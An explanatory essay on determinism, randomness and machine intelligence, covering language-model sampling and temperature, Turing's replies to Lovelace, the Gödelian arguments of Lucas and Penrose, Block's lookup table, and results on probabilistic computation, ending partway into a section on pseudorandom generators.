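# Can a deterministic program be generally intelligent, and does sampling make a language model nondeterministic?

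## The two questions and the terms they need

A computer program is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same inputs. Most ordinary software works this way. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, seem not to, because they often give different answers to the same question. People who argue about whether these models could be intelligent therefore tend to argue about determinism too, and they often treat two separate questions as one.

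Suppose a teacher tells a class that a neural network is a fixed set of equations running on a computer, so its output can never vary. A student objects that she typed the same prompt into a chatbot twice and got two different answers. The equations did stay the same between the two runs, and the answers did differ. The teacher and student disagree about whether to call a fixed network that outputs probabilities nondeterministic when a program draws its answers at random.

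But the teacher may have meant that the program can't really think or want anything, which people often imply when they say "it's only a fixed set of equations." That raises the separate question of whether a program could be generally intelligent, or pursue goals, if its inputs determine its output. General intelligence is roughly the ability to do well across a very wide range of tasks or environments, though definitions differ. A machine that has it is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

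Even if the student is right about her chatbot, that doesn't settle whether a deterministic program can be generally intelligent. A lottery machine is effectively random and a pocket calculator is deterministic, but neither is generally intelligent. The two questions are connected only for people who believe that no deterministic program can think, because it matters to them whether a language model that samples randomly still counts as deterministic. For everyone else, the student's observation is mostly an engineering matter.

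### Terms

The meaning of most of these words depends on which inputs the speaker is counting. For example, a program that prints today's date is deterministic if the computer's clock counts as an input along with the command, but not if the command is the only input.

- *Deterministic*: the stated inputs fix the output. Given the keystrokes 2 + 2, a working calculator always shows 4.
- *Stochastic*: the stated inputs fix a probability distribution over outputs. Given only the instruction to roll, a fair die shows each face with probability one sixth.
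- *Nondeterministic*: the stated inputs do not fix the output, whether or not anyone can put probabilities on it. The address of a news site does not fix what its front page will show tomorrow. (Theoretical computer science also uses the word for an imaginary machine that explores all branches of a computation at once. That sense plays no part here.)
- *Irreproducible*: repeated runs give different outputs in practice, whatever the cause. Atıl, Aykent and colleagues, in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, start from a case that many users notice: an online language model varies its answer to the same input under settings that ought to rule this out.
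- *Pseudorandom generator*: a deterministic procedure that stretches a short starting number into a long sequence that looks random. Computer solitaire shuffles its cards with one.
- *Seed*: that starting number, which fixes everything the generator will produce. Two solitaire players who enter the same deal number get the same cards.
- *Agent*: anything that takes in observations and acts on them, such as a chess program or, at the simple end, a thermostat.
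- *Policy*: the rule that maps what an agent has observed to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A goalkeeper who always dives left follows a deterministic policy; one who dives left half the time, at random, follows a stochastic one.

A deterministic program can produce irreproducible results. For example, a solitaire program that takes its seed from the clock and doesn't record it is deterministic given the seed, but its deals are irreproducible for the player, who can't find out what the seed was.

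### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary of tokens is fixed and typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe the process step by step in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run. The network takes in all the text so far, starting with the user's prompt, and computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores, called logits, can be negative and need not add up to any particular total. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. Then a separate piece of code, the sampler, picks one token. The program appends that token to the text and repeats the process.

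The network's part of this loop involves no chance. It computes scores from the text through a long series of multiplications, sums and similar operations, using weights already fixed by training. Developers do use randomness during training, for instance by zeroing some internal values at random, but as Hydari and Iqbal point out, they normally switch that off once the network is in use. The same text, with the same weights and the same numerical conditions, gives the same scores.

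Write z_1 to z_K for the scores of the K tokens in the vocabulary. Softmax then gives token i the probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + exp(z_2 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to 1. T is the temperature, a positive number that whoever runs the model can choose. At T = 1 it has no effect. Lowering T widens the gaps between the scores, which shifts probability toward the highest-scoring options, while raising T makes the probabilities more even. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) traces the name to a formal analogy with statistical mechanics, in which a cold system stays near its lowest energy states and a hot one spreads out over many.

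Hydari and Iqbal's example is a customer-support system that has only four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking the customer to clarify and −1.0 for denying the request. Softmax turns them into these probabilities:

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request |
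|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

The ranking is the same in every row, but at T = 1 a random sampler will escalate about one case in five, and the customer will notice the difference.

A sampler can always take the most probable token instead of drawing at random. This is called greedy decoding, or "temperature zero", and it uses no random numbers. Setting the temperature T to zero in the formula would mean dividing by zero, so programmers usually treat it as a special case. The name is reasonable because the random draw approaches the greedy choice as T shrinks towards zero, except when tokens tie for the top score. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject, gives this limit explicitly. If two tokens tie, the limit splits the probability evenly between them,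 whereas greedy code picks one by a fixed rule, typically whichever comes first in the vocabulary, and so stays deterministic. The drawback of greedy decoding is that its text is dull and can become repetitive. People generally find sampled text more varied and closer to how humans write.

A low temperature makes a model's output more predictable. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes this as making the model "more deterministic", as many people do, but that isn't quite right on the definitions above, since the stated inputs either fix the output or they don't. *The temperature parameter* (2026), a University of New Mexico teaching page, shows one model's answers to a request for an unconventional cat name, made three times at each of three temperatures. At 0.2, all three answers were versions of "Sir Whiskerflame", two of them with "von Purrington" attached.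 At 1.4, the answers were "SpaghettiOs", "Zorblax" and "Sir Whiskerclaw of the Moonlit Mews". Three answers per setting is a tiny sample, but it shows that the wording still varied at the low setting.

### Two tokens and one number

The sampler makes its random draw by using one number u, which is at least 0 and less than 1, to choose a token according to the network's probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, and after the prompt "Tomorrow it will" the network gives "rain" a probability of 0.7 and "snow" a probability of 0.3. The sampler outputs "rain" if u is below 0.7 and "snow" otherwise.

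Take u = 0.75. The output is "snow", and it will be "snow" on every later run with the same prompt and the same u. The output is a function of the two together:

output = F(prompt, u)

Now suppose that someone knows the prompt and has no information about u, except that every value is equally likely. All they can write down is a distribution:

output ~ (rain 0.7, snow 0.3)

where the sign ~ means "is a random draw from". Both lines describe the same machine at the same moment. The first is deterministic given the prompt and u, and the second is stochastic given the prompt alone. Hydari and Iqbal write down the same pair of expressions for a full-length answer, and they list what has to stay fixed for the first one to hold: the weights, the text that the network receives, the state of the random-number generator, the decoding procedure and the numerical environment.

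The decoding procedure is on that list because changing it can change which word a given u produces. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 increases rain's share of the ruler from 0.7 to about 0.84, so u = 0.75 now gives "rain". Two samplers with the same distribution can also produce different words from the same u. If the temperature stays at 1 but another programmer puts snow at the start of the ruler, from 0 to 0.3, u = 0.75 again gives "rain".

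The number u typically comes from a pseudorandom generator. One small enough to run by hand multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Dividing that remainder by 16 gives u. Seed 5 leads to 12, so u is 0.75 and the original sampler outputs "snow". Seed 10 leads to 5, so u is 0.3125 and the output is "rain". Each result becomes the input for the next step (seed 5 gives 12, 15, 14, 9 and so on), so one seed also supplies a u for every later token. A generator this small repeats itself after at most sixteen numbers, which makes it unsuitable for real work, but the pseudorandom generators used in practice are deterministic too.

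This extends from one token to a whole answer. Two copies of the same network, given the same prompt and the same seed, compute the same probabilities and receive the same u, so they output the same first token. They then have the same text and the same generator state, so the second token also matches, as does every later one. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script that tests this on two copies of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. With sampling on, the two outputs should agree token for token on an ordinary processor with matching software. If the seeds differ, the texts can diverge at any step, after which each copy continues a different text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different continuations of just 20 tokens.

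Whether such a program is deterministic or stochastic depends on where we draw the system boundary between the program and its inputs. If a programmer writes the seed into the code, the prompt is the only input and determines the answer. If the program reads a new seed from the clock on every run, the prompt alone does not determine the answer. The same applies to policies. If the observation is the text so far and the action is the next token, the network with a greedy sampler follows a deterministic policy. If the sampler instead draws the token at random and the observation does not include u, the policy is stochastic.

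### Three objects called "the model"

The teacher and the student also use the word "model" for different things. The teacher means the network, which takes in text and outputs a list of probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3 in the example. Something outside the network then picks a word.

A researcher who downloads GPT-2 and uses it to continue a sentence is running a second object, the network together with its sampler. This object returns text, and its inputs include the prompt, the temperature and the seed, all of which the researcher can set.

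The student was using a deployed service, in which a company runs the network, the sampler and other software on its own machines, and customers reach them over the internet. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, lists "model" as a request field that the developer fills with a name such as gpt-6-astra. The provider may update the network behind that name or change the system around it. The service may also add text the customer didn't type, such as hidden instructions or web search results, so two requests that look identical to the customer can reach the network as different texts.

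Customers of a service often can't change the sampler's settings either. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, the model accepts a temperature only when the developer has turned off its step-by-step reasoning; otherwise, a request that sets one returns an error. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many developers' models, lists temperature among the settings that Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet no longer supports. As most people use these systems, a student couldn't switch either one to greedy decoding to settle the classroom argument.

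A statement that is true of one of these objects may be doubtful when applied to another. The developer Cohere tells its customers in *Temperature* that a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output". This is true of a network with a greedy sampler under fixed numerical conditions, but it is doubtful for hosted services, given the experience that Atıl and colleagues describe. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) therefore distinguishes the randomness that designers add, and can switch off, from variation that persists at temperature zero without any sampling.

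## 1843 to 1989: whether a rule-following machine can think, from Lovelace to Penrose

### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Her remark is about whose ideas the Engine's output contains. People often read it as a complaint about a slightly different issue, determinism: the Engine would always give the same output from the same orders and data.

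More than a century later, the British mathematician Alan Turing took up her remark in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) as one of nine objections to the idea that machines could think. The paper also proposed what we now call the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing's first answer to Lovelace was that the Engine was universal. Given enough storage and speed, it could have imitated any machine that steps between distinct states according to a table, including any other digital computer. So if any such machine can originate something, the Engine could have too. This doesn't show that any of them can originate anything.

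Another version of the objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he worked out what to expect hastily and carelessly. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that a mind presented with a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet nobody knows whether White can force a win. Those rules determine the answer, just as a deterministic program determines its output, but the program's author may have no way to find the output except by running the program.

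A critic can reply that a machine can surprise people without being original. A pocket calculator will surprise almost anyone who asks it for the square root of 7,391, and nobody calls it original. Turing expected a similar objection. He thought his critic would probably say that the surprise came from a creative act by Turing himself, and he answered only that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much creativity. So surprise can't distinguish machines from people, but it also isn't evidence that a machine has originated anything.

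Turing had already argued, in a 1948 report called *Intelligent Machinery*, that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, or if it seems to have no plan, we feel little temptation to call it intelligent. One person may therefore call a machine intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, does not. Turing suggested an experiment with a chess-playing "paper machine", a set of written rules that a person carries out by hand. A poor player in another room, who receives only the moves, may find it hard to tell whether he is playing the rules or another poor player, but the person carrying out the rules knows which it is.

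Turing's best reply to Lovelace came in a 1951 BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* He accepted her remark as a description of how people used computers at the time, when a mathematician planned the whole procedure in advance, but not of how people could use them. He also noticed that readers are tempted to add the word "only" to her sentence, so that it means a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. He agreed that a machine can only do what we order, but said we may have no idea what our orders will lead to, just as someone who plants a seed needn't understand germination. If a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated it.

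Turing was thinking of machines that learn. In the 1950 paper he had proposed writing a program for something like a child's mind and then educating it, and he expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil. If originality has to start from nothing, a taught machine's ideas belong to its teachers, but human originality is in doubt too. As Turing pointed out, nobody can be certain that his own original work wasn't the growth of a seed that teaching had planted in him.

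### Dice, radium and the digits of π

None of these replies depends on randomness, but Turing repeatedly discussed machines that use it. In the 1948 report he called a machine "partially random" if, at some points, a random process picks among several permitted operations, and "determined" if not. He noted that a determined machine can look partially random, for example if it bases its choices on the digits of π instead of throws of dice. As he wrote in the 1950 paper, this means that watching a machine won't normally reveal whether it has a random element.

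Suppose two machines repeatedly choose between replies A and B. One throws a die and prints A for an even number. The other reads the decimals of π in order (1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5 and so on) and prints A for an even digit, so its replies begin B, A, B, B, B, A, A, B. Nobody has found a bias in the digits of π, so counting the As and Bs won't distinguish the machines. An observer who thinks of π can check the replies against its digits, and a die would match twenty in a row only about one time in a million. But the observer has to guess the rule first, and there are infinitely many possible rules. The observer can never eliminate them all, because for any finite record of replies, some deterministic program prints exactly that record.

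So behaviour alone can't prove that a machine is nondeterministic. Since the Turing test measures only behaviour, anyone who accepts it as a test of intelligence has no reason to ask whether a machine that passes has a random element.

Turing's experiments show that the source of the random numbers matters little. For the 1948 report, he worked out on paper how a small learning machine would behave if its table of rules had gaps. When the machine reached a gap, it chose an entry at random and kept it provisionally. A reward made all the provisional entries permanent, and a punishment erased them. In his example, the machine soon got stuck printing B and A alternately, until a punishment broke the cycle. Turing made the random choices using a row of random digits he had written out beforehand, so those digits and the rewards and punishments together determined everything the machine did, just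 as a seed and a prompt determine the output of a language model with a sampler.

Turing found two uses for a random element. One was to help a digital computer imitate an analogue calculating machine, which might give a slightly inaccurate value for π that the computer can't predict exactly. In his 1950 paper, Turing suggested that the computer pick at random from 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. An interrogator would then find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart. A language model's sampler performs the same operation on tokens. Turing used it to match the spread of the analogue machine's answers.

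The other use was search. He thought it probably wise to include a random element in a learning machine, because learning is a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and a systematic search may have to get through an enormous block of possibilities that contains no solutions. He gave the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. This is an odd choice, because his argument was about problems with many satisfactory solutions, and the only such number is 81. Counting up from 51 reaches it on the thirty-first try, whereas guessing at random takes about 150 tries on average.

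Turing mentioned radium in the 1951 talk while discussing free will. He conceded that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, while a programmed computer's behaviour is completely determined. He suggested that our feeling of free will may be an illusion, or that we may really have free will although nobody can tell this from our behaviour. In both cases, a machine that imitates a brain has to appear to have free will, and its designers could arrange this with a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. He didn't think they really needed either, because it isn't difficult to design a machine that looks random to anyone who doesn't know how it works. He added that a random element, however the designers supply it, "does not solve our main problem", which was how to program a machine to think.

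Turing may have believed that brains are partly random. Jack Copeland, who edited these papers, reports that Turing's colleague, the mathematician Max Newman, remembered him having a deep-seated conviction that the real brain has a roulette wheel somewhere in it. If Newman was right, Turing thought a deterministic machine could imitate a brain even though he believed the brain was partly random.

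### Unpredictable programs

On the Manchester University computer, Turing set up a small program whose replies looked random but weren't. It used 1,000 of the machine's roughly 165,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to a number they hadn't tried. Trying all of the roughly 10^16 possible numbers, at two seconds each, would take more than 600 million years. In a thousand years, which he suggested as a reasonable time for the investigation, an observer could try fewer than two in every million.

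His target was the argument that people can't be machines because no complete set of laws describes how they behave. If a thousand years of observation can't uncover the laws of one tiny program, our failure to find such laws for people doesn't show that there aren't any. He reports no attempt to meet the challenge and doesn't print the program, so this is an illustration rather than an experiment. It still illustrates that a deterministic program can be unpredictable in practice. It also counts against treating unpredictability as a mark of mind, because nobody would call this program intelligent.

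Intelligence might still require unpredictability. In *Does intelligence imply contradiction?*, Frosini (2008) offers a proof that any sufficiently intelligent entity is unpredictable to a limited observer, even in a deterministic world. His model world is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change together according to one fixed rule, so each state of the grid determines the next. An observer watches an entity and its environment but can distinguish only a finite number of states of each. One of the entity's possible states is "absent". Frosini defines the entity's intelligence as the number of steps it continues to exist after the observer first sees it. He calls the entity contradictory if the observer sees the same state of entity and environment twice, and the entity then acts differently the second time.

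The proof uses the pigeonhole principle: if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons share a hole. Suppose the observer can distinguish m states of the entity and n states of the environment, which makes k = m × n combinations. If the entity survives for more than k steps, the observer must see some combination twice. If each combination always led to the same next one, the events between the two sightings would repeat forever, and the entity would never die. Frosini assumes that it does die, and that the environment, as the observer sees it, always responds to the same combination in the same way. So the entity must have responded differently to the same combination at different times.

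The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends heavily on the definitions. Suppose a lamp is in a room that never changes, and an observer can see it only as on or off, so that k = 2. The observer checks once an hour, finds the lamp on 1,000 times in a row, and then finds it burnt out. By Frosini's definition, the lamp has an intelligence of 999. It is also contradictory, because the definition counts the lamp's failure as a change in its behaviour, so "on" led to "on" 999 times and to "off" once.

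Frosini considers similar cases, a swinging pendulum and a tossed coin. He answers that a human observer can imagine stopping or destroying the object, meets no resistance, and so attributes little or no intelligence to it. People may well think about coins this way, but the proof doesn't use that reasoning, and it covers every observer with finitely many perceptible states, including the one watching the lamp. The result is therefore about limited observers. Anything mortal that lasts long enough, in an environment that looks regular, must eventually do something that such an observer could not have predicted. This does confirm, by a different argument, that an entity can be unpredictable in a fully deterministic world, even though someone who knew the whole grid and its rule could calculate every step.

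In one of Frosini's simulations, 1,000 players each met the same 20 partners and either cooperated or didn't each time. About half the players never switched, and in all 100 runs the top scorer was a player who had. But the players who never switched could get only two totals, one for always cooperating and one for never cooperating. The other 500 or so switched at random and had hundreds of chances to beat both totals, so one of them could win by luck, without anything we would ordinarily call intelligence.

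### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Other critics argued that people can reach truths that machines can't. They started from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with rules of inference that a machine could check. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that some machine M can produce exactly the truths of arithmetic that Lucas can produce.
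2. M follows fixed rules, so the sentences it produces are the theorems of some formal system F.
3. If F is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, Gödel's method yields a sentence G that is true exactly when F does not prove it.
4. A consistent F cannot prove G. So G is true, and M will never produce it.
5. Lucas can follow this reasoning and see that G is true. He can therefore produce a truth that M can't, which contradicts step 1.

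M could have been any machine, so Lucas concluded that no machine is equivalent to his mind. The engineers can't repair M by adding G to its axioms, because the enlarged system will have its own unprovable sentence.

Turing had dealt with a version of this eleven years earlier, using his own theorem about machines. Given a machine M that answers yes-or-no questions, one can build a second machine D that asks M whether D will ever answer "yes", and then does the opposite. D stays silent if M answers "yes", and answers "yes" if M answers "no", so M must get the question wrong or never answer it. Turing accepted that every machine has such a limit, but he objected that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of one, and that people often give wrong answers themselves. He added that a person who catches one machine out has beaten only that machine, and a cleverer one may be able to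 answer the question.

In a lecture from the same period, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing added that mathematicians probably can't avoid making mistakes if they are sometimes to find an entirely new method. A machine that closely imitated a mathematician would make mistakes too. This matters because steps 3 and 4 apply only if M's output is consistent.

Most of Lucas's critics focused on consistency. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already made the main objection in *Minds and Machines* (1960). Gödel's reasoning lets anyone prove that if F is consistent, then G is true, but F can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, Lucas has to know that F is consistent. F is supposed to be a set of rules rich enough to reproduce everything a human mathematician can prove, and nobody knows how to check that such a set is consistent.

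Lucas answered that anyone who offers M as a model of the mind has to vouch for its consistency, because an inconsistent system of the ordinary kind proves every sentence, and people don't believe everything. He admitted that people contradict themselves, but said that when they notice, they treat it as a mistake and correct it. That seems true, but a programmer can write a program that does this too, by having it withdraw earlier statements when a contradiction turns up. The statements such a program prints over its lifetime needn't be the theorems of any consistent system, so step 2 no longer supports Lucas's argument.

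Two other replies don't depend on human fallibility. C. H. Whitely (1962) gave the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can see that it is true and assert it, but that hardly shows that the rest of us have a higher kind of mind. Paul Benacerraf concluded in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967) that Lucas's argument shows at most that if I am a machine, I can't establish which machine I am. That would limit my knowledge of myself without ruling out that I am a machine.

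The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He focused on mathematicians as a community more than on one man's mind. Mathematicians can explain their proofs to each other and settle disagreements. If they all judged proofs by a single algorithm and knew what it was, they could construct its Gödel sentence and see that it was true, though the algorithm could not prove it. So either they use no algorithm, or they use one that they could never recognise as their own. Penrose found the second possibility incredible, because mathematics proceeds by steps that people can make obvious to one another. He suggested that the brain uses a non-computable physical process, which a future theory of quantum gravity would describe.

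The logician Martin Davis replied in 1990 that the step from a system to its Gödel sentence is mechanical, so a computer can carry it out. Special insight could be needed only to see that the system is consistent, and people have a poor record of judging this. Eminent logicians, including Gottlob Frege, have proposed systems that turned out to be inconsistent. Most logicians who have written about the argument reject it on similar grounds.

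Even if the argument succeeded, it would show a limit of computability, not of determinism. Step 2 requires that a program could list every sentence M might produce, not that M produce the same ones on every run. Lucas considered a machine with a randomising device, and replied that its designers could restrict the device to steps that keep the machine consistent. Whichever of these steps it chose, the machine would still prove only theorems of one system, and G isn't among them. If the designers let the device choose freely, the machine might print G by luck, but it might just as well print the negation of G. Turing made a similar remark in 1951 about a machine that eventually prints every possible statement. It would print true and false statements about equally often, so its verdicts would be worthless.

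Letting the machine toss coins therefore wouldn't defeat Lucas's argument, and a theorem of 1956 confirms that coin tosses don't let programs compute any function they couldn't compute without them. Penrose describes a toy universe that is deterministic but not computable. Its state is a pair of whole numbers, and the rule for the next pair depends on whether a certain computation ever stops. Each state fixes the next, yet no program can work out the whole sequence, because no program can tell in every case whether a computation will stop. A mind that worked this way would escape Lucas's argument completely, even though it was deterministic. Lucas later used his argument against determinism in *The Freedom of the Will* (1970), but that requires the extra assumption that a deterministic account of a person would also be computable.

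### Block's lookup table

The American philosopher Ned Block accepted for the sake of argument that a machine could pass the Turing test, and asked whether that would make it intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he limited the test to a fixed time, for example an hour, in which two people at keyboards can have only finitely many different conversations. He imagined a very large team recording every conversation in which the second party's replies make sense, and a machine that stores them all. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. It repeats this each time the interrogator types, matching the whole conversation so far, until the hour is up.

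The machine answers as sensibly as the team did, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence on display belongs to the people who compiled the list. He concluded that intelligence depends on both the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever an interrogator types and the kind of internal process that produces them.

Turing had considered a similar machine in the *Heretical Theory* lecture. He granted that a sufficiently elaborate machine could do very well in any range of tests, but he expected it to be found out because it would repeat the same sort of mistake and be unable to correct itself. Block's machine avoids this during the test because the team's list includes conversations in which the interrogator complains of a mistake and receives a sensible correction. The list covers only an hour of conversation, so the machine cannot reply after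 that.

The obvious objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. If an interrogator types 100 times in the hour and has 1,000 sensible things to type each time, there are 10^300 possible conversations, and the observable universe contains only around 10^80 atoms. Block replied that his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is, so a machine that is possible in principle is enough to refute them. In *Can Machines Think?* (1985), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that since no real machine could store that many replies, one that keeps giving sensible answers to unrestricted questions must be doing something cleverer than looking them up. The two positions are compatible, because good conversation can be excellent evidence of the right sort of internal process without being the same thing as intelligence.

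In Block's description, the machine picks at random among the stored conversations that match the one so far. Given only the interrogator's words, it is stochastic, and it may answer the same opening question differently on different days. The team could make it deterministic by storing a single reply for each conversation so far. It would seem exactly as stupid as before, because both versions only match text against a list. Yet many people who share Block's verdict would probably say they object to how fixed the machine is, since the team settled every reply in advance.

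Suppose a program works out what a question means, recalls relevant facts, composes an answer and checks it for mistakes, taking any random numbers it needs from a fixed seed. The seed and the interrogator's words determine its replies as completely as the table determines those of Block's machine. But Block's reason for calling the table unintelligent doesn't apply, because this program works out its own answer when the question arrives. Someone who rejects Block's verdict and calls the table intelligent because it answers well doesn't need the coin either, since the table passes the test with or without it.

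## 1956 to 1997: what computer science proved about programs that toss coins

Block's lookup table answers just as well without its coin, but some other program might use random bits to do something that no deterministic program can. Computer scientists have studied this possibility for all programs. At first they ignored how long the programs take, and in the 1970s they started to count the steps.

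### What coins add to computability

In *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956), De Leeuw, Moore and colleagues imagined a computer that reads an endless tape of coin tosses, each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and prints symbols as it goes. The group, which included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked whether such a machine could list a set of symbols that no deterministic machine could.

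The machine may print different things on different runs, so they defined the set it lists in two ways. Under the looser definition, the set consists of every symbol that the machine has a better than even chance of eventually printing. Under the stricter one, the machine must have a nonzero chance of printing exactly that set. They proved that if p is a computable number, meaning that a program can work out as many of its digits as anyone wants, then a deterministic machine can list every set that the coin-tossing machine lists in either sense. One half is computable, so a machine that tosses a fair coin can't list any set that a deterministic machine can't.

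For the looser definition, the proof uses a deterministic machine that simulates the original. It goes through every possible sequence of one toss, then two, then three, and so on, and works out what the original would have printed on each. If the original prints "17" on five of the eight sequences of three tosses, which is more than half, the deterministic machine prints "17" too. As the sequences get longer, the share on which the original prints a given symbol never falls, because the original never erases what it has printed. That share approaches the probability that the original ever prints the symbol, so it passes one half for exactly the symbols in the set. If the coin is biased and gives a one with probability p, the deterministic machine gives a sequence of n tosses containing k ones the weight p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), which it can calculate closely enough if p is computable.

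The stricter definition needs one more step. In one of the paper's examples, the machine counts the zeros before the first 1 and uses that count to choose which function to tabulate. It tabulates function 3 only if the tosses begin 0001, which happens one time in 16 with a fair coin. But a programmer can write 0001 into the machine so that it always tabulates function 3. Whenever a machine has some chance of printing exactly a given set, fixing some finite sequence of opening tosses in this way makes that set the majority outcome, and the simulation can then print it.

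A machine that tosses a fair coin forever and copies the tosses onto its output will, with probability 1, print an uncomputable sequence, which is one that no program can print without coins. Phillips ends *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, a set of slides on the paper, by objecting that the result therefore seems to be nonsense, because it seems that coins must add something. However, the machine prints a different sequence on each run, and the probability of getting any particular one is zero. Since nobody can choose which sequence comes out, the machine can't be used to answer a question whose answer is uncomputable.

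The theorem has an exception for coins whose bias is uncomputable. Suppose the nth binary digit of p is 1 if the nth computer program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. No program can print those digits, but a machine with this coin can toss it many times, count the ones and read the digits off the proportion. This is slow, because each further binary digit takes about four times as many tosses, and twenty digits take about a trillion. De Leeuw and colleagues proved that a machine with such a coin can list exactly the sets that a deterministic machine can list when given the digits of p on a tape, so the extra power comes from the uncomputable information in the bias and not from the randomness. Nobody knows how to make a coin with such a bias, and nobody could check that they had made one, since any finite record of tosses also fits a computable bias.

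So a program that uses ordinary coins can't compute anything that deterministic programs can't. But simulating it by trying every sequence of tosses can be too slow to be practical. If the original tosses 100 coins, the simulation has about 1.3 × 10^30 sequences to try, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion per second. As Phillips notes, the paper warns that its results give no information about the relative speeds of machines on finite tasks.

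### What coins add to speed

Computer scientists usually call a program efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps on an input of length n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient deterministic program can solve. The corresponding class for programs that toss coins is BPP, or bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) credits John Gill with defining it in 1974. A problem is in BPP if some efficient program that tosses fair coins gives the right answer to every input with probability at least 2/3. The probability is over the tosses, so a program that is always right on most inputs but usually wrong on a few doesn't qualify.

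Suppose we want to know whether (x + 2)(x + 3) and x² + 6x + 2 are the same formula. A program can pick a whole number x at random from 1 to 100 and compare the two values. They agree only at x = 4, so the program will notice the difference 99 times in 100. With one variable we don't need randomness, because two different quadratics agree for at most two values of x, so trying any three is enough. But with 50 variables, each appearing to at most the second power, trying three values for each variable means checking 3^50 combinations, or about 7 × 10^23. Multiplying out the formulas can produce just as many terms. If the program instead picks every variable at random from 1 to 10,000 and compares the formulas once, it will miss a difference at most one time in 100.

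The definition's figure of 2/3 isn't important, because we can run the program several times with fresh tosses and take the majority answer. If each run is wrong with probability 1/3, the majority of three runs is wrong with probability 7/27, or about 26%. The error falls exponentially with more runs. By a standard bound, the majority of k runs is wrong with probability at most e^(−k/18), so 1,261 runs reduce the error to below 2^−101.

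In 1978 Leonard Adleman used this to show that a fixed string of bits could replace the coin tosses. He proved it for programs that err in only one direction, and Charles Bennett and Gill extended it to all of BPP in 1981. The argument for inputs of 100 bits goes as follows.

1. There are 2^100 possible inputs. Using majority votes, we push the chance of a wrong answer below 2^−101 for every one of them.
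2. Imagine a table with a row for each input and a column for each possible string of tosses. We mark a cell if the program gives a wrong answer to that input with those tosses. In every row, fewer than one cell in 2^101 has a mark.
3. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. This is called the union bound. So the share of columns with a mark anywhere in them is less than 2^100 × 2^−101, which is one half.
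4. More than half the columns therefore have no marks at all. Any one of these is a fixed string of "tosses" that gives the right answer to every 100-bit input.

If a programmer builds such a string into the program, the result is deterministic, efficient and never wrong on inputs of that length. Even an opponent who knows the string can't find an input of that length that makes the program give a wrong answer.

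The argument shows that good strings exist by counting the bad ones, but it doesn't tell us which string to use. To check a particular string, we would have to try it on all 2^100 inputs and already know the right answers. We would also need a new string for every input length, so the argument doesn't give us the single program for all inputs that P requires.

In practice, a programmer could get around most of this by choosing the string at random. Doubling the number of runs reduces the error per input to about 2^−200, so a random string has less than one chance in 2^100 of failing on even one 100-bit input. She could toss the coins once, while writing the program, and store the results. The program itself would toss no coins, and it would almost certainly be right about every such input, although she couldn't prove that it was.

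### Pseudorandom bits

A pseudorandom generator that stretches a short seed into a long string would be more convenient than storing a long string for every input length, if its output were good enough. Before 1982, people judged generators mostly by whether they passed a list of statistical tests, such as having about as many ones as zeros. Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali, and separately Andrew Yao, set a much stronger standard, that the output should pass every test an efficient program could carry out.

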